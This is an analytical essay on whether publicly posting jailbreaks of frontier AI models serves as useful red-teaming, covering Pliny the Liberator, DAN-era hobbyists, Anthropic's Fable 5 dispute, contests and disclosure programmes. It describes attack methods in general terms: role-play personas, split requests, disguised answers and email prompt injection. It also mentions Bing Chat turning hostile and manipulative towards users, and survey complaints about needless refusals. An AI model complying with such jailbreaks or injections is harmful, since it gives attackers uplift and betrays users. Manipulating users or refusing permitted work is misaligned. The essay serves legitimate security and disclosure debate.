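# Is public jailbreaking of frontier AI models useful red-teaming or harmful?

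## What jailbreaking is, and the case its practitioners make for doing it in public

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output its safeguards should block. People have written jailbreaks for chatbots since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many of them post what works on social media, where anyone can copy it. The best known is a pseudonymous hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator. He and others like him describe the practice as free red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does, and as a defence of open information. Their critics want coordinated disclosure, the software industry's custom of telling the maker of a flawed product first and publishing after an agreed time. The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable ones available, because their help is most likely to matter to someone with bad intentions.

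### The safeguards

Developers use several safeguards to prevent harmful answers. One of them, refusal training, changes the model itself. Human raters compare the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer, including polite refusals of harmful requests. This works fairly well on plain questions. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, answered plain questions about illegal activity only about 5% of the time. Adding a jailbreak prompt to the same questions raised the figure to 52% on average, and to 100% with the most effective prompt.

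System instructions are text that the company running a chatbot places ahead of every conversation, usually where the user can't see it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes in his blog series *Prompt injection* that many chat products add safety rules this way. ChatGPT's image generator, for instance, had a long list of restrictions on what it should draw. Such rules are easy to change, but they reach the model in the same stream of text as the user's words, which can counteract them.

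A safety classifier is a separate AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks dangerous requests or answers. Shen and colleagues tested three early ones. OpenAI's own filter cut the average success rate of jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 from 69% to 59%, and the other two cut it by three percentage points or less. One of those two, from the chipmaker Nvidia, was designed specifically to catch jailbreaks. The tests date from 2023, so the results are a poor guide to how well current classifiers work.

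A company that runs its model as an online service can also monitor accounts. It can look across all its users for signs of an attack, block the pattern, and warn or ban the people behind it. In October 2025 OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described rapid-response systems of this kind for attacks on the company's browser agent. Willison, who is sceptical of most such defences, liked this one because a new attack should work for only a short time.

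Most jailbreaks get a user one answer, or one kind of answer. A universal jailbreak is a single method that unblocks a wide range of forbidden requests. Pliny, who specialises in them, calls them skeleton keys in the Latent Space podcast interview *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025). Publication matters most for these jailbreaks because, although finding one may take talent, any reader can then use it just by adding a question.

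### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, a term Willison coined. Prompt injection is hostile text hidden in material that an AI application reads, which makes the application act against its own user. Willison (2024) tried again to distinguish the two in a March post, "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing".

In an everyday jailbreak, a chatbot declines to write explicit song lyrics, and the user finds a wording that gets them anyway. Willison's example of prompt injection is an assistant that reads and sends your email. A stranger sends you a message containing instructions for the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to the stranger's address, and it does so without your seeing it. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes a milder version in academia, where some research papers contained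 hidden instructions for any AI reviewer to give a positive review.

The difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking matters for whether to publish, because different people get hurt. The victim of a prompt injection is the application's user. If somebody posts a working injection against a popular email assistant, every customer is exposed until the vendor fixes it, and most of them will never hear of the danger, so the usual argument for coordinated disclosure fully applies. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the model's other users are not harmed. A jailbreak can harm people outside the conversation, but only if the model's answer gives the attacker uplift, meaning more ability to do harm than they could get from everything else already available. The case for keeping a jailbreak secret therefore depends on how much uplift the model can provide.

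In March 2024 Willison thought jailbreaks did very little harm. He saw the usual risk as the "screenshot attack", in which somebody tricks a model into saying something embarrassing and posts a picture of it. He had heard of no real crime that depended on a jailbreak. That judgement is now dated, because by late 2025 Anthropic had reported that attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, for malicious work. Pliny discussed the case at some length with Latent Space.

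The two attacks also overlap in practice. Safety rules in system instructions are vulnerable to injection, and Willison acknowledges that an injection will sometimes jailbreak a model. Experts also disagree about how to classify particular attacks. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* recounts an exchange on X in which Pliny doubted that a new attack using invisible text counted as prompt injection, and Willison replied with his distinction. Pliny lists prompt injection among his own best skills, so calling him a "jailbreaker" does not establish which argument about secrecy applies to a given post.

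### DAN and the hobbyists

The early jailbreaks were mostly role-play. The most famous, DAN, short for "do anything now", had ChatGPT play a character who didn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. Users copied and altered it, then posted their variants. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a website called JailbreakChat, where visitors could upload universal jailbreaks and vote them up or down based on whether they worked. The most popular rose to the top of the page.

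Shen and colleagues give the best picture of this scene. They collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, drawing on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. The people who shared the prompts had labeled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts, 632 of which posted only once. Only 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days. The most active account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and moved on to newer models as they came out.

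Most of these prompts did not last. The researchers grouped them by similar wording into 131 families, nine in ten of which had fewer than nine members. These small families circulated for 42 days on average, while the eleven larger ones lasted about 208 days. The original DAN family first appears in the data on 8 January 2023 and stops spreading in October. The researchers tentatively attribute this to OpenAI's fixes. One of the five most effective prompts they tested had been online for over 240 days.

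Their tests show that OpenAI took most of a year to block these jailbreaks, and that the fix was shallow. They took five prompts from each big family and tried each prompt with 390 forbidden questions, five times per question. The average success rate was 69% against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, still 67% against the June version, and 10% against the version of 6 November. The 69% slightly overstates the jailbreaks' effect, because OpenAI's list of forbidden uses then included political lobbying, and the model answered 97% of those questions without a jailbreak. The November model also refused to add one and one when the question was wrapped in an old jailbreak, so OpenAI had apparently trained its system to detect the familiar wording. Small automatic changes to that wording raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% back up to 86%.

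Posting a jailbreak publicly spreads it, but also helps, intentionally or not, to stop it working, so people who want to keep using one have a reason to keep it quiet. In the study, users of a Discord server asked one another not to publicly post a family of jailbreaks they liked, for fear that somebody would notice. The jailbreaks took 142 days to reach Reddit.

Most people who jailbreak chatbots are amateurs. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of roughly 900 chatbot users, 60 women and 168 men had tried a jailbreak. Their reasons split almost evenly between testing the system's limits, entertainment, and getting information that the chatbot had refused them. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than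 ordinary chats, even in communities dedicated to jailbreaking. It concludes that if truly novel attacks come only from research papers, publishing those papers is the bigger hazard.

The hobbyists' largest meeting place was the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak. It had 12,800 members after six months and more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology site, members got no warning, and the ban notice cited only Rule 8, which forbids interfering with the normal use of Reddit. No report of a reinstatement has surfaced. X, the social network where Pliny posts, has also become stricter. He noticed that its new terms of service, in force from 15 January 2026, forbid jailbreaking meant to override safety controls.

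Members and sympathisers called the ban censorship, a word many of them also use for the safeguards. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* is an angry blog post with little evidence, but it clearly states the complaint that people pay for these tools, cannot control them, and now may not discuss the limits either. Irritation with the safeguards extends well beyond jailbreakers. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of AI assistant users, 26 of the 170 people who described a frustration named censorship, by which they meant needless refusals and blocked creative writing. Only false answers drew more complaints.

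### Pliny the Liberator

OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a jailbreak for it at 2:29 that afternoon. VentureBeat (2024) interviewed him soon afterwards and found that he had already jailbroken models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. A host of the Latent Space podcast credited him with breaking GPT-5.1 within a day.

Pliny puts many of his prompts in a public collection, Libertas. He also founded BASI, a Discord server where people learn jailbreaking and compete at it, which had close to 40,000 members by December 2025. The show notes to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* describe a smaller group around him, BT6, which has 28 members and vets them for skill and integrity. BT6 does paid security work. Its members push clients to let them publish the data, and John V, who appeared on the podcast with Pliny, said that some clients lose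 interest when asked. Pliny also sat out a paid jailbreaking challenge from Anthropic over publication of the data.

He told VentureBeat in 2024 that model providers had been in touch with him and were impressed, that some of his income came from contract red-teaming, and that he had received many warnings but had never been banned.

### His argument

Part of the case for jailbreaking in public is temperament: "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." The rest consists of separate claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

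Pliny told VentureBeat that guardrails and content filters are "relatively fruitless endeavors". There is good evidence for the modest version of this claim, that a determined expert will get through. It includes his own record and *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Willison reports that they attacked 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, and that contestants in a public competition beat all 12. Pliny goes further and thinks guardrails have very little to do with real-world safety, because a seasoned attacker will "very quickly just switch models". That holds only if an equally useful model with weaker safeguards is available, and it applies only to seasoned attackers. A safeguard that he can beat but that stops nearly everyone else still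 has some value, and he has said himself that strict filters which wipe the whole conversation were among the hardest things he faced.

Pliny would work on everything around the model instead of on guardrails. BT6 looks at the email account, the browser and the other tools that a company connects to its AI, and recommends repairs there before any retraining. He gives the example of an agent that knows your grandmother's credit card number and leaks it through a hole in the surrounding software. This is again an empirical claim, this time about engineering, and it is persuasive for prompt injection. Willison, who is no enthusiast for jailbreaking, gives much the same advice. The advice carries over badly to a jailbreak that asks for dangerous knowledge, because the text of the answer is itself the harm, and repairs to the surrounding software can't help once that text is on the screen. Pliny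 would leave that problem to safety work in the physical world.

The claim that restrictions block legitimate uses is hard to dispute. He mentions humour, songs, and medical and financial analysis, and the survey answers about needless refusals are consistent with this. But no survey can settle how many songs it is worth blocking to block one weapon recipe.

His appeal to "freedom of information, freedom of speech" is an argument about values from the start. He expects people and models to become so close that restricting a model also restricts the mind: "it's not just about the models, it's about our minds too." Someone might hold this principle firmly for explicit lyrics but give it up for nerve agents, and where they stop applying it depends on what they think free access is for.

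Pliny's strangest claim is that taking off the "chains" would help by "lessening the chances of a future adversarial situation between humans and sentient AI". This is a prediction, but nobody can test it in practice. It assumes that AI will be sentient, that it will care how people treated earlier models, and that a jailbreak counts as kind treatment. Pliny gave VentureBeat no argument for any of these assumptions.

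The public-interest case rests on the empirical claim that jailbreakers do the developers' testing for them: "in a way we're helping do their job for them." John V adds that AI security startups copy material from the BASI server to build their own filters, which would be a real benefit if true, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI patched the GPT-4o jailbreak, but Pliny said in the same article that to his knowledge none of his jailbreaks had ever been fully patched, and that a few retries or a couple of changed words would bring one back. If he is right, that strengthens his case that guardrails are futile but weakens his case that posting jailbreaks gets them repaired. He can still argue that the posts show the public what current AI can really do, but that doesn't do the developers' job for them.

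## What public attacks reveal and whether they lead to fixes

Posting a jailbreak improves safety only if the developer notices the post, reproduces the result, and changes a classifier or retrains the model, and if the change holds when people vary the attack. The best-documented fixes so far followed organised contests and private reports. It is hard to find a post by Pliny that anyone has traced to a lasting fix.

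### From post to fix

A public post about a jailbreak often leaves out information the developer needs. A screenshot of an answer may not show the prompt, the number of tries, or which model wrote the text. The developer can fill some of these gaps from its own logs. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives research on jailbreaks as a reason for keeping customers' data for 30 days on Fable 5, a highly capable model released in June 2026. If the post does include the prompt, everyone else gets it at the same time as the developer.

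Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking gives a technique the worst score for discoverability if it is already public, and the best if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. But a jailbreak whose output takes an attacker no further than existing tools starts at the lowest overall rating, however widely people have shared it.

Reproducing a jailbreak takes repeated runs because a model's answers vary. Someone also has to judge whether each answer is harmful, which is difficult. For a public challenge in 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude grade answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall, and 10% of those on one question.

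Once the developer has reproduced the attack, it can retrain the model to refuse. OpenAI's early attempts at this mostly caught the familiar wording of old jailbreaks. A developer can instead change a classifier, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how. Staff write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, such as recipes for mustard (permitted) and mustard gas (forbidden). Claude then writes many example prompts and answers of both kinds to train the classifiers, including translations and versions in the style of known jailbreaks. When a new attack appears, staff can revise the list and generate new examples.

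A published jailbreak can help most clearly by becoming one more style in the classifiers' training data. Anthropic doesn't say how many of its known jailbreaks came from social media. Training classifiers this way works well. On 10,000 machine-written attacks, the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in the sample.

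Variants of known attacks are hard to block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, reports that further testing had found two broad weaknesses in the first version. Some attacks split a harmful request into pieces that each looked innocent, and others had the model disguise its answer. The original system judged questions and answers separately, so it missed harm that was visible only when the two were read together. A replacement that read both sides of the conversation cut successful attacks by more than half, but needed 50% more computing power. Anthropic reduced that requirement by screening all traffic with a lightweight detector that reads the model's internal activity, and sending only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier.

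*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished system, which adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. In 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Disguising answers had been among the most successful strategies in the public challenge eleven months earlier, so this is a fairly good example of public attacks contributing to a better defence, although Anthropic also credits its later testing.

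Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has dealt with an old attack. In June 2026 Willison, a close observer, wondered whether Anthropic had ever addressed a class of automated attacks that researchers published in 2023. He pointed to the classifiers as the relevant work.

The quickest well-documented fix began with a report by Amazon researchers, which led to a US order against Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that within about two weeks the company had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also causes more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for how often it blocks variants of the technique.

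Pliny said in 2024 that none of his jailbreaks had ever been fully patched. He was talking about models that relied heavily on refusal training, and he seems to have been right about refusals. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that users can coax nearly any language model past its refusals, and that this is a longstanding limitation. A developer that believes this has little reason to act on every post demonstrating it. Pliny's remark is poor evidence about classifiers, which have improved a lot since 2024, but only in the few subjects they cover.

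### Pliny's claim against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a few trusted partners could use, but has much stronger safeguards. When its classifiers detect a sensitive request about hacking or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Shortly after the launch, Pliny announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, he said he had used several AI agents together to get useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. He posted screenshots and what he said were the model's system instructions.

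The claim spread, and Schneier (2026), one of the best-known writers on computer security, treated the bypass as established in a short post, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny's post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. In its 12 June statement, the company didn't name him but similarly said that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it so far had produced either benign answers or minor findings.

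Much of this disagreement goes away if one asks separately whether the model answered a request it would normally refuse, whether Pliny got past a classifier, and whether the output was dangerous.

The model very probably did drop a refusal, since Anthropic itself says the method relied on coaxing the model to keep responding after it had refused. But Anthropic also says Fable 5 did not write some of the posted outputs, and SecurityWeek doesn't report which model did. If it was Opus 4.8, the classifiers may have been working as intended, but that is a guess.

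There is no good public evidence that Pliny got past a classifier. The classifiers run separately from the model, so talking the model out of a refusal doesn't switch them off. SecurityWeek's list of sensitive areas that trigger the weaker model doesn't include psychological manipulation, so there may have been no classifier checking an answer on that subject. Anthropic said a wider review of recent usage found no sign of anyone getting past the safeguards to genuinely dangerous content, but outsiders can't check the usage logs, and the company had a commercial interest in the result. The system instructions don't help Pliny's case, because Anthropic publishes them and doesn't try to stop people from extracting them.

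Anthropic said the outputs that did come from Fable 5 contained only general information already available in public sources. A chemist could check that claim by comparing the screenshots with a textbook. But if Pliny had obtained something dangerous, he could hardly have proved it in public without causing harm by publishing it. A successful jailbreak can also make the model's answers less accurate. In Anthropic's tests of attacks on its earlier classifiers, some methods cut the model's score on a set of PhD-level science questions from 74% to 32%. Others lowered it much less, which Anthropic found worrying.

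Anthropic's reply also depends on a narrow definition of "jailbreak". Its spokesperson reserved the word for attacks that bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon, but it ordinarily covers any attack that gets a model to answer what it was meant to refuse. Anthropic used the word more loosely itself three weeks later, when *Redeploying Fable 5* classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor, meaning that it got past the classifiers but only reached material very unlikely to be harmful. Pliny's post is decent evidence that the model's refusals failed, but weak evidence of anything worse.

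### Organised contests

Contests let many outsiders attack a model with the developer's permission. An early large one took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped run it, published the results in 2024. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff et al., 2023) describes HackAPrompt, an online contest held in 2023. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports the results of a much bigger contest that the security startup Gray Swan ran in 2025.

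| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Prizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | about 17,000 conversations with eight models | graphics cards | judges accepted about 15% |
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | about 2,800 | over 600,000 prompts against three models | over $35,000 | all three models gave way |
| Anthropic's invited test | 183 active | over 3,000 hours in two months | up to $15,000 | no universal jailbreak |
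| Anthropic's public challenge, 2025 | 339 who passed at least one question | over 300,000 chats, about 3,700 hours | $55,000 | four passed every question, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents | about $170,000 | over 60,000 successes |

The success rates can't be compared because each contest set different tasks. HackAPrompt mostly asked people to make a model print a specific phrase against its instructions. Gray Swan's contestants attacked AI agents with prompt injections, for instance to get at private data. Zou and colleagues found that nearly all the agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts. They also found that an attack on one agent often worked on others, so one company's fix does little to protect its competitors.

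Anthropic's two events best show what a contest can establish. In the first, invited participants looked for a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by prototype classifiers, answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. Anthropic opened an improved version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons.

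Anthropic offered no prize at first, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quotes a Twitter user who complained that the community was doing the company's work "with no reward". On the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The system held for five days. On 9 February Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that someone had passed every level but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). By 13 February Anthropic had reviewed the entries and concluded that one of the four people or teams to pass every level had found one, while another entry was borderline.

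Counting only universal jailbreaks as successes makes a defence look stronger than it is. Willison (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, made this objection to the invited test, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. The objection is reasonable, because an attacker with one particular weapon in mind doesn't need every answer. The public challenge's results included partial successes, with 339 people getting past at least one question. However, the first question was about handling a nerve agent safely, and DeepSeek's R1 model answered it without any jailbreak when Willison tried it.

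The contest conditions also made Anthropic's system easier to beat than it would be in normal use. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that everyone faced the same target. On a live product, it could have updated the classifiers and investigated people who repeatedly triggered them.

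In a contest, many outsiders with odd ideas still attack the same target, which is the most useful part of public jailbreaking. The developer also gets complete records, including the failed attempts that people don't post on X. Anthropic tested its classifiers this way before putting them into its products, so it could learn from a successful attack without exposing customers. But the organiser chooses the target and the questions, decides what counts as a win, and usually controls the data. Someone like Pliny attacks whatever the company releases, on the day it comes out, and publishes what he likes.

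That control was central to Pliny's quarrel with Anthropic. He tried the challenge, but VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* (2025) says that a fault in the website let him and others advance through the levels without jailbreaking the model. He then chose not to compete for the $30,000 bounty. The notes to Latent Space's interview list his complaints as interface bugs, failures by the automatic judge, changing requirements, and Anthropic's unwillingness to open the data.

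Anthropic addressed part of this in its published results. It admitted that its grader made errors, but calculated that a corrected grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. It regraded the entries of two people who had stopped one question short, and paid the two finishers who hadn't qualified for the advertised prizes. It also asked participants to follow its disclosure policy, and published the winners' names with only a general account of their methods. Anthropic did change the prize terms during the week, though the change added money.

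The complaint about data reflects a disagreement about values that better software wouldn't settle. Publishing the data would have let other developers and independent researchers learn from the attacks. It would also have given everyone working methods for getting chemical weapons information when most models had no comparable classifiers. Publication is much easier to defend when the forbidden answers are harmless, as they were in the first HackAPrompt, whose organisers released the prompts. The 2025 edition included a track run with Pliny, and the organisers published that dataset too.

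### Whether a jailbreak shows failed alignment

Some writers on AI risk think jailbreaks reveal something worse than a security flaw: a failure of alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic of these writers, suggested after the first ChatGPT jailbreaks in December 2022 that training a capability out of a neural network may be much harder than training it in. He expected more unpleasant surprises to follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, quoted him in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* (2022) and noted that users had broken through the safeguards almost immediately.

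One answer to Yudkowsky is that nobody needs to remove the capability as long as the restraint on using it holds. A chemist can know how explosives work and still refuse to discuss them with strangers. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why restraint holds so much better in chemists than in chatbots.

The LessWrong post *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter and calling it "misalignment"* makes the critics' case that when a user works hard to get a model to say something forbidden, and it does, this is misuse, because the user got what they asked for. Commenters who mostly agreed made an exception for Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in early 2023 became hostile and manipulative towards users who hadn't set out to provoke it, a result that neither Microsoft nor the users wanted. Another commenter thought the right label depended on how much effort it took to get the unwanted result.

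*Jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment* takes the other side. Inner misalignment means that training has left a model with a different goal from the one its developers intended. A commenter who largely agreed, but disliked that framework, pointed out that short jailbreaks are easy to find, that software can find them automatically, and that many work on more than one model. They added that Pliny could still break new models in well under an hour. These facts make it hard to dismiss jailbreaks as isolated bugs. They don't establish that the model has such a goal, because a model that simply fails to recognise a disguised request would behave the same way.

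The effort test seems the most useful of these suggestions. If a specialist needs several AI agents and many attempts, as Pliny apparently did with Fable 5, the result mainly shows how much protection there is against a determined user. If anyone can get through with an ordinary rewording, the model probably never learned the rule. A classifier can block both kinds of attack, but it doesn't change how the model behind it would respond, so a developer can fix a jailbreak completely without fixing the alignment problem.

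## Private reporting to developers: what it accepts and where it fails

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the maker, who confirms it and writes a patch. The finder publishes once customers can install the patch or an agreed deadline passes, so the maker can't delay publication indefinitely. When Anthropic finds a serious flaw in another organisation's software, for example, it aims to publish details after 30 days or once a patch is out. It allows 45 days for less serious flaws.

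A flaw in shared code can affect many companies at once, so someone has to coordinate their response. Katie Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, compares a set of flaws disclosed that October to one that Dan Kaminsky found in 2008 in the internet's address system. She expects many more such cases as people use AI to audit the same foundational code.

Since 1988 the coordination centre CERT/CC has taken reports of software vulnerabilities, arranged fixes among the affected companies, and then published advisories. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) want something similar for jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

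### Why jailbreaks fit the system badly

A software patch usually corrects a mistake in the code, and the maker can check that the old attack no longer works. A jailbreak has no such mistake to correct, and a variant may get past the retrained model or the new classifier. Anthropic concedes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will make the AI disregard them. No fix can therefore be final, but such a prompt may be hard to find, and a fix that makes a jailbreak take a month instead of an hour is well worth having. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods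 can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Anthropic's two-week fix for the Amazon researchers' jailbreak supports them, at least for one narrow technique.

It is hard to say when secrecy about a jailbreak should end, because there is no definite patch to wait for before publishing, as there is with a software bug. Models never become immune to jailbreaks, so any deadline has to depend on a weaker condition, such as the developer having had a fair chance to respond.

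When a jailbreak also works on competitors' models, the finder has to decide whom to tell. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people to send separate reports to every affected organisation, which is sensible, but each extra recipient could leak the method. Reports about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are even harder to handle because the developer can release a safer version but can't repair the copies people already have.

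A model's answers vary, so a reporting programme also has to decide how often an attack must work to qualify. OpenAI (2026) requires a reported prompt injection to work at least half the time. That threshold would suit jailbreaks less well, because a jailbreaker can keep retrying until the developer notices, while the victim of a prompt injection may encounter the hostile text only once.

### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

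Security professionals disagree about whether to treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), security executives at Google and Google DeepMind respectively, argue against using the same reporting system for both. They want people to report unsafe answers through the feedback buttons in Google's products, which record the model version and the context. They think the remedy is long-term training of the whole model.

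Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that the fixes have to take so long. They think a dangerous jailbreak should be handled much like a software flaw, with a confidential report, a severity grade and an urgent repair. When they tried Google's reporting buttons, the thumbs-down form gave no acknowledgement and no way to track a report. Neither that form nor a separate one for illegal content had space to describe the jailbreak method. The thumbs-down button records a single bad answer, so it seems poorly suited to reporting a technique that produces thousands of them.

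It can be hard to agree on whether a jailbreak even took place. According to *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*, Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws), argued that the Amazon finding behind the US order against Fable 5 involved no jailbreak. In her view, defenders should be able to ask a model to find bugs, fix them and write tests for the fix. Anthropic called it a minor jailbreak.

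The disagreement narrows when one considers what the model produced. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful answers that are already available online, and few people would want a security team to drop its other work for those. A method that reliably extracts help with a chemical weapon is more urgent, even if it is labeled a "content issue".

Developers also disagree about more conventional flaws in AI products. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security research, describes how the security company Wiz told six makers of AI coding assistants that a malicious code repository could trick users into approving changes to files outside their project. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem, and two others were still working on it. Anthropic disputed that this was a vulnerability, although the company had added warnings nine days before the report arrived.

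### Two papers that warned developers first

Researchers who publish their work have mostly followed a loose version of coordinated disclosure. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Andy Zou and colleagues, showed that software could generate jailbreaks automatically and that many of these worked on models from different companies. Zou and his colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

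The researchers then released the full method, arguing that it was simple, that similar techniques were already in the literature, and that any dedicated team would eventually discover it. The companies blocked the examples in the paper, but the software could produce more. The private warning gave the companies time to block known attacks but did not lead to a general defence.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, from April 2024, reported that the longer inputs newer models could accept had opened another way to jailbreak them. Anthropic first briefed other developers in confidence, then published because it wanted more people working on the problem and expected others to find the method anyway. It also had a partial defence, screening and altering prompts before they reached the model, which cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test.

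Both groups published enough for others to study and repeat the attack, and in that respect they resemble Pliny. But unlike someone who posts a screenshot on launch day, they also warned the developers and gave other researchers a systematic account of when the attack worked.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accept

The three companies' general bounties don't pay for ordinary jailbreaks. Anthropic limits its bounty to infrastructure and code, and asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address with enough detail to reproduce them. OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems such as hijacked agents. It excluded jailbreaks, but may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. The second condition is the harder one for jailbreaks to meet.

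Google launched its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. Google says it doesn't think a reward programme is "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the maximum for an outstanding report at $30,000.

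Anthropic and OpenAI handle the most dangerous subjects through special programmes. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited experienced testers to look for universal jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the main reward. Anthropic opened its programme for hacking-related jailbreaks on the bounty platform HackerOne after the US order. The table gives the terms of all three.

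| Programme | What it accepts | Who can take part | Main reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | universal jailbreaks | invited testers | up to $25,000 in 2025 | no disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, hacking | potential jailbreaks of Fable 5 | anyone | none | no secrecy agreement; finder and Anthropic coordinate timing |
| OpenAI, biology | universal jailbreaks | accepted applicants | $50,000 | secrecy agreement |

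OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set a narrow test. A single prompt had to get answers to all five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The secrecy agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication. A tester whose method worked on four questions might get a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion, but couldn't publish the result even if OpenAI paid nothing.

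Keeping a working weapons prompt secret is easy to defend, even after a fix, because it may still work on another company's model. Secrecy about a jailbreak's existence, or about how long a company took to fix it, is much harder to defend, because that information helps customers and governments judge the product and is of little use to an attacker. Moussouris told Barton-Cooper and Gleave that she saw no reason to sign a confidentiality agreement just to be allowed to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay.

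Anthropic's hacking programme is closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants may publish after coordinating the timing, and may tell other affected companies. They think Anthropic offers these terms for hacking but not for weapons because of outside pressure, since the order gave the company a strong reason to show it could handle reports. That is plausible, though Anthropic could also reasonably think that a weapons jailbreak needs more secrecy. That need doesn't explain why the secrecy has to last after a fix.

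Even Anthropic's general rules give researchers less freedom to publish than Anthropic gives itself when it reports to other companies. It supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation and sets no deadline for giving it. A software maker that receives a report from Anthropic gets 30 or 45 days.

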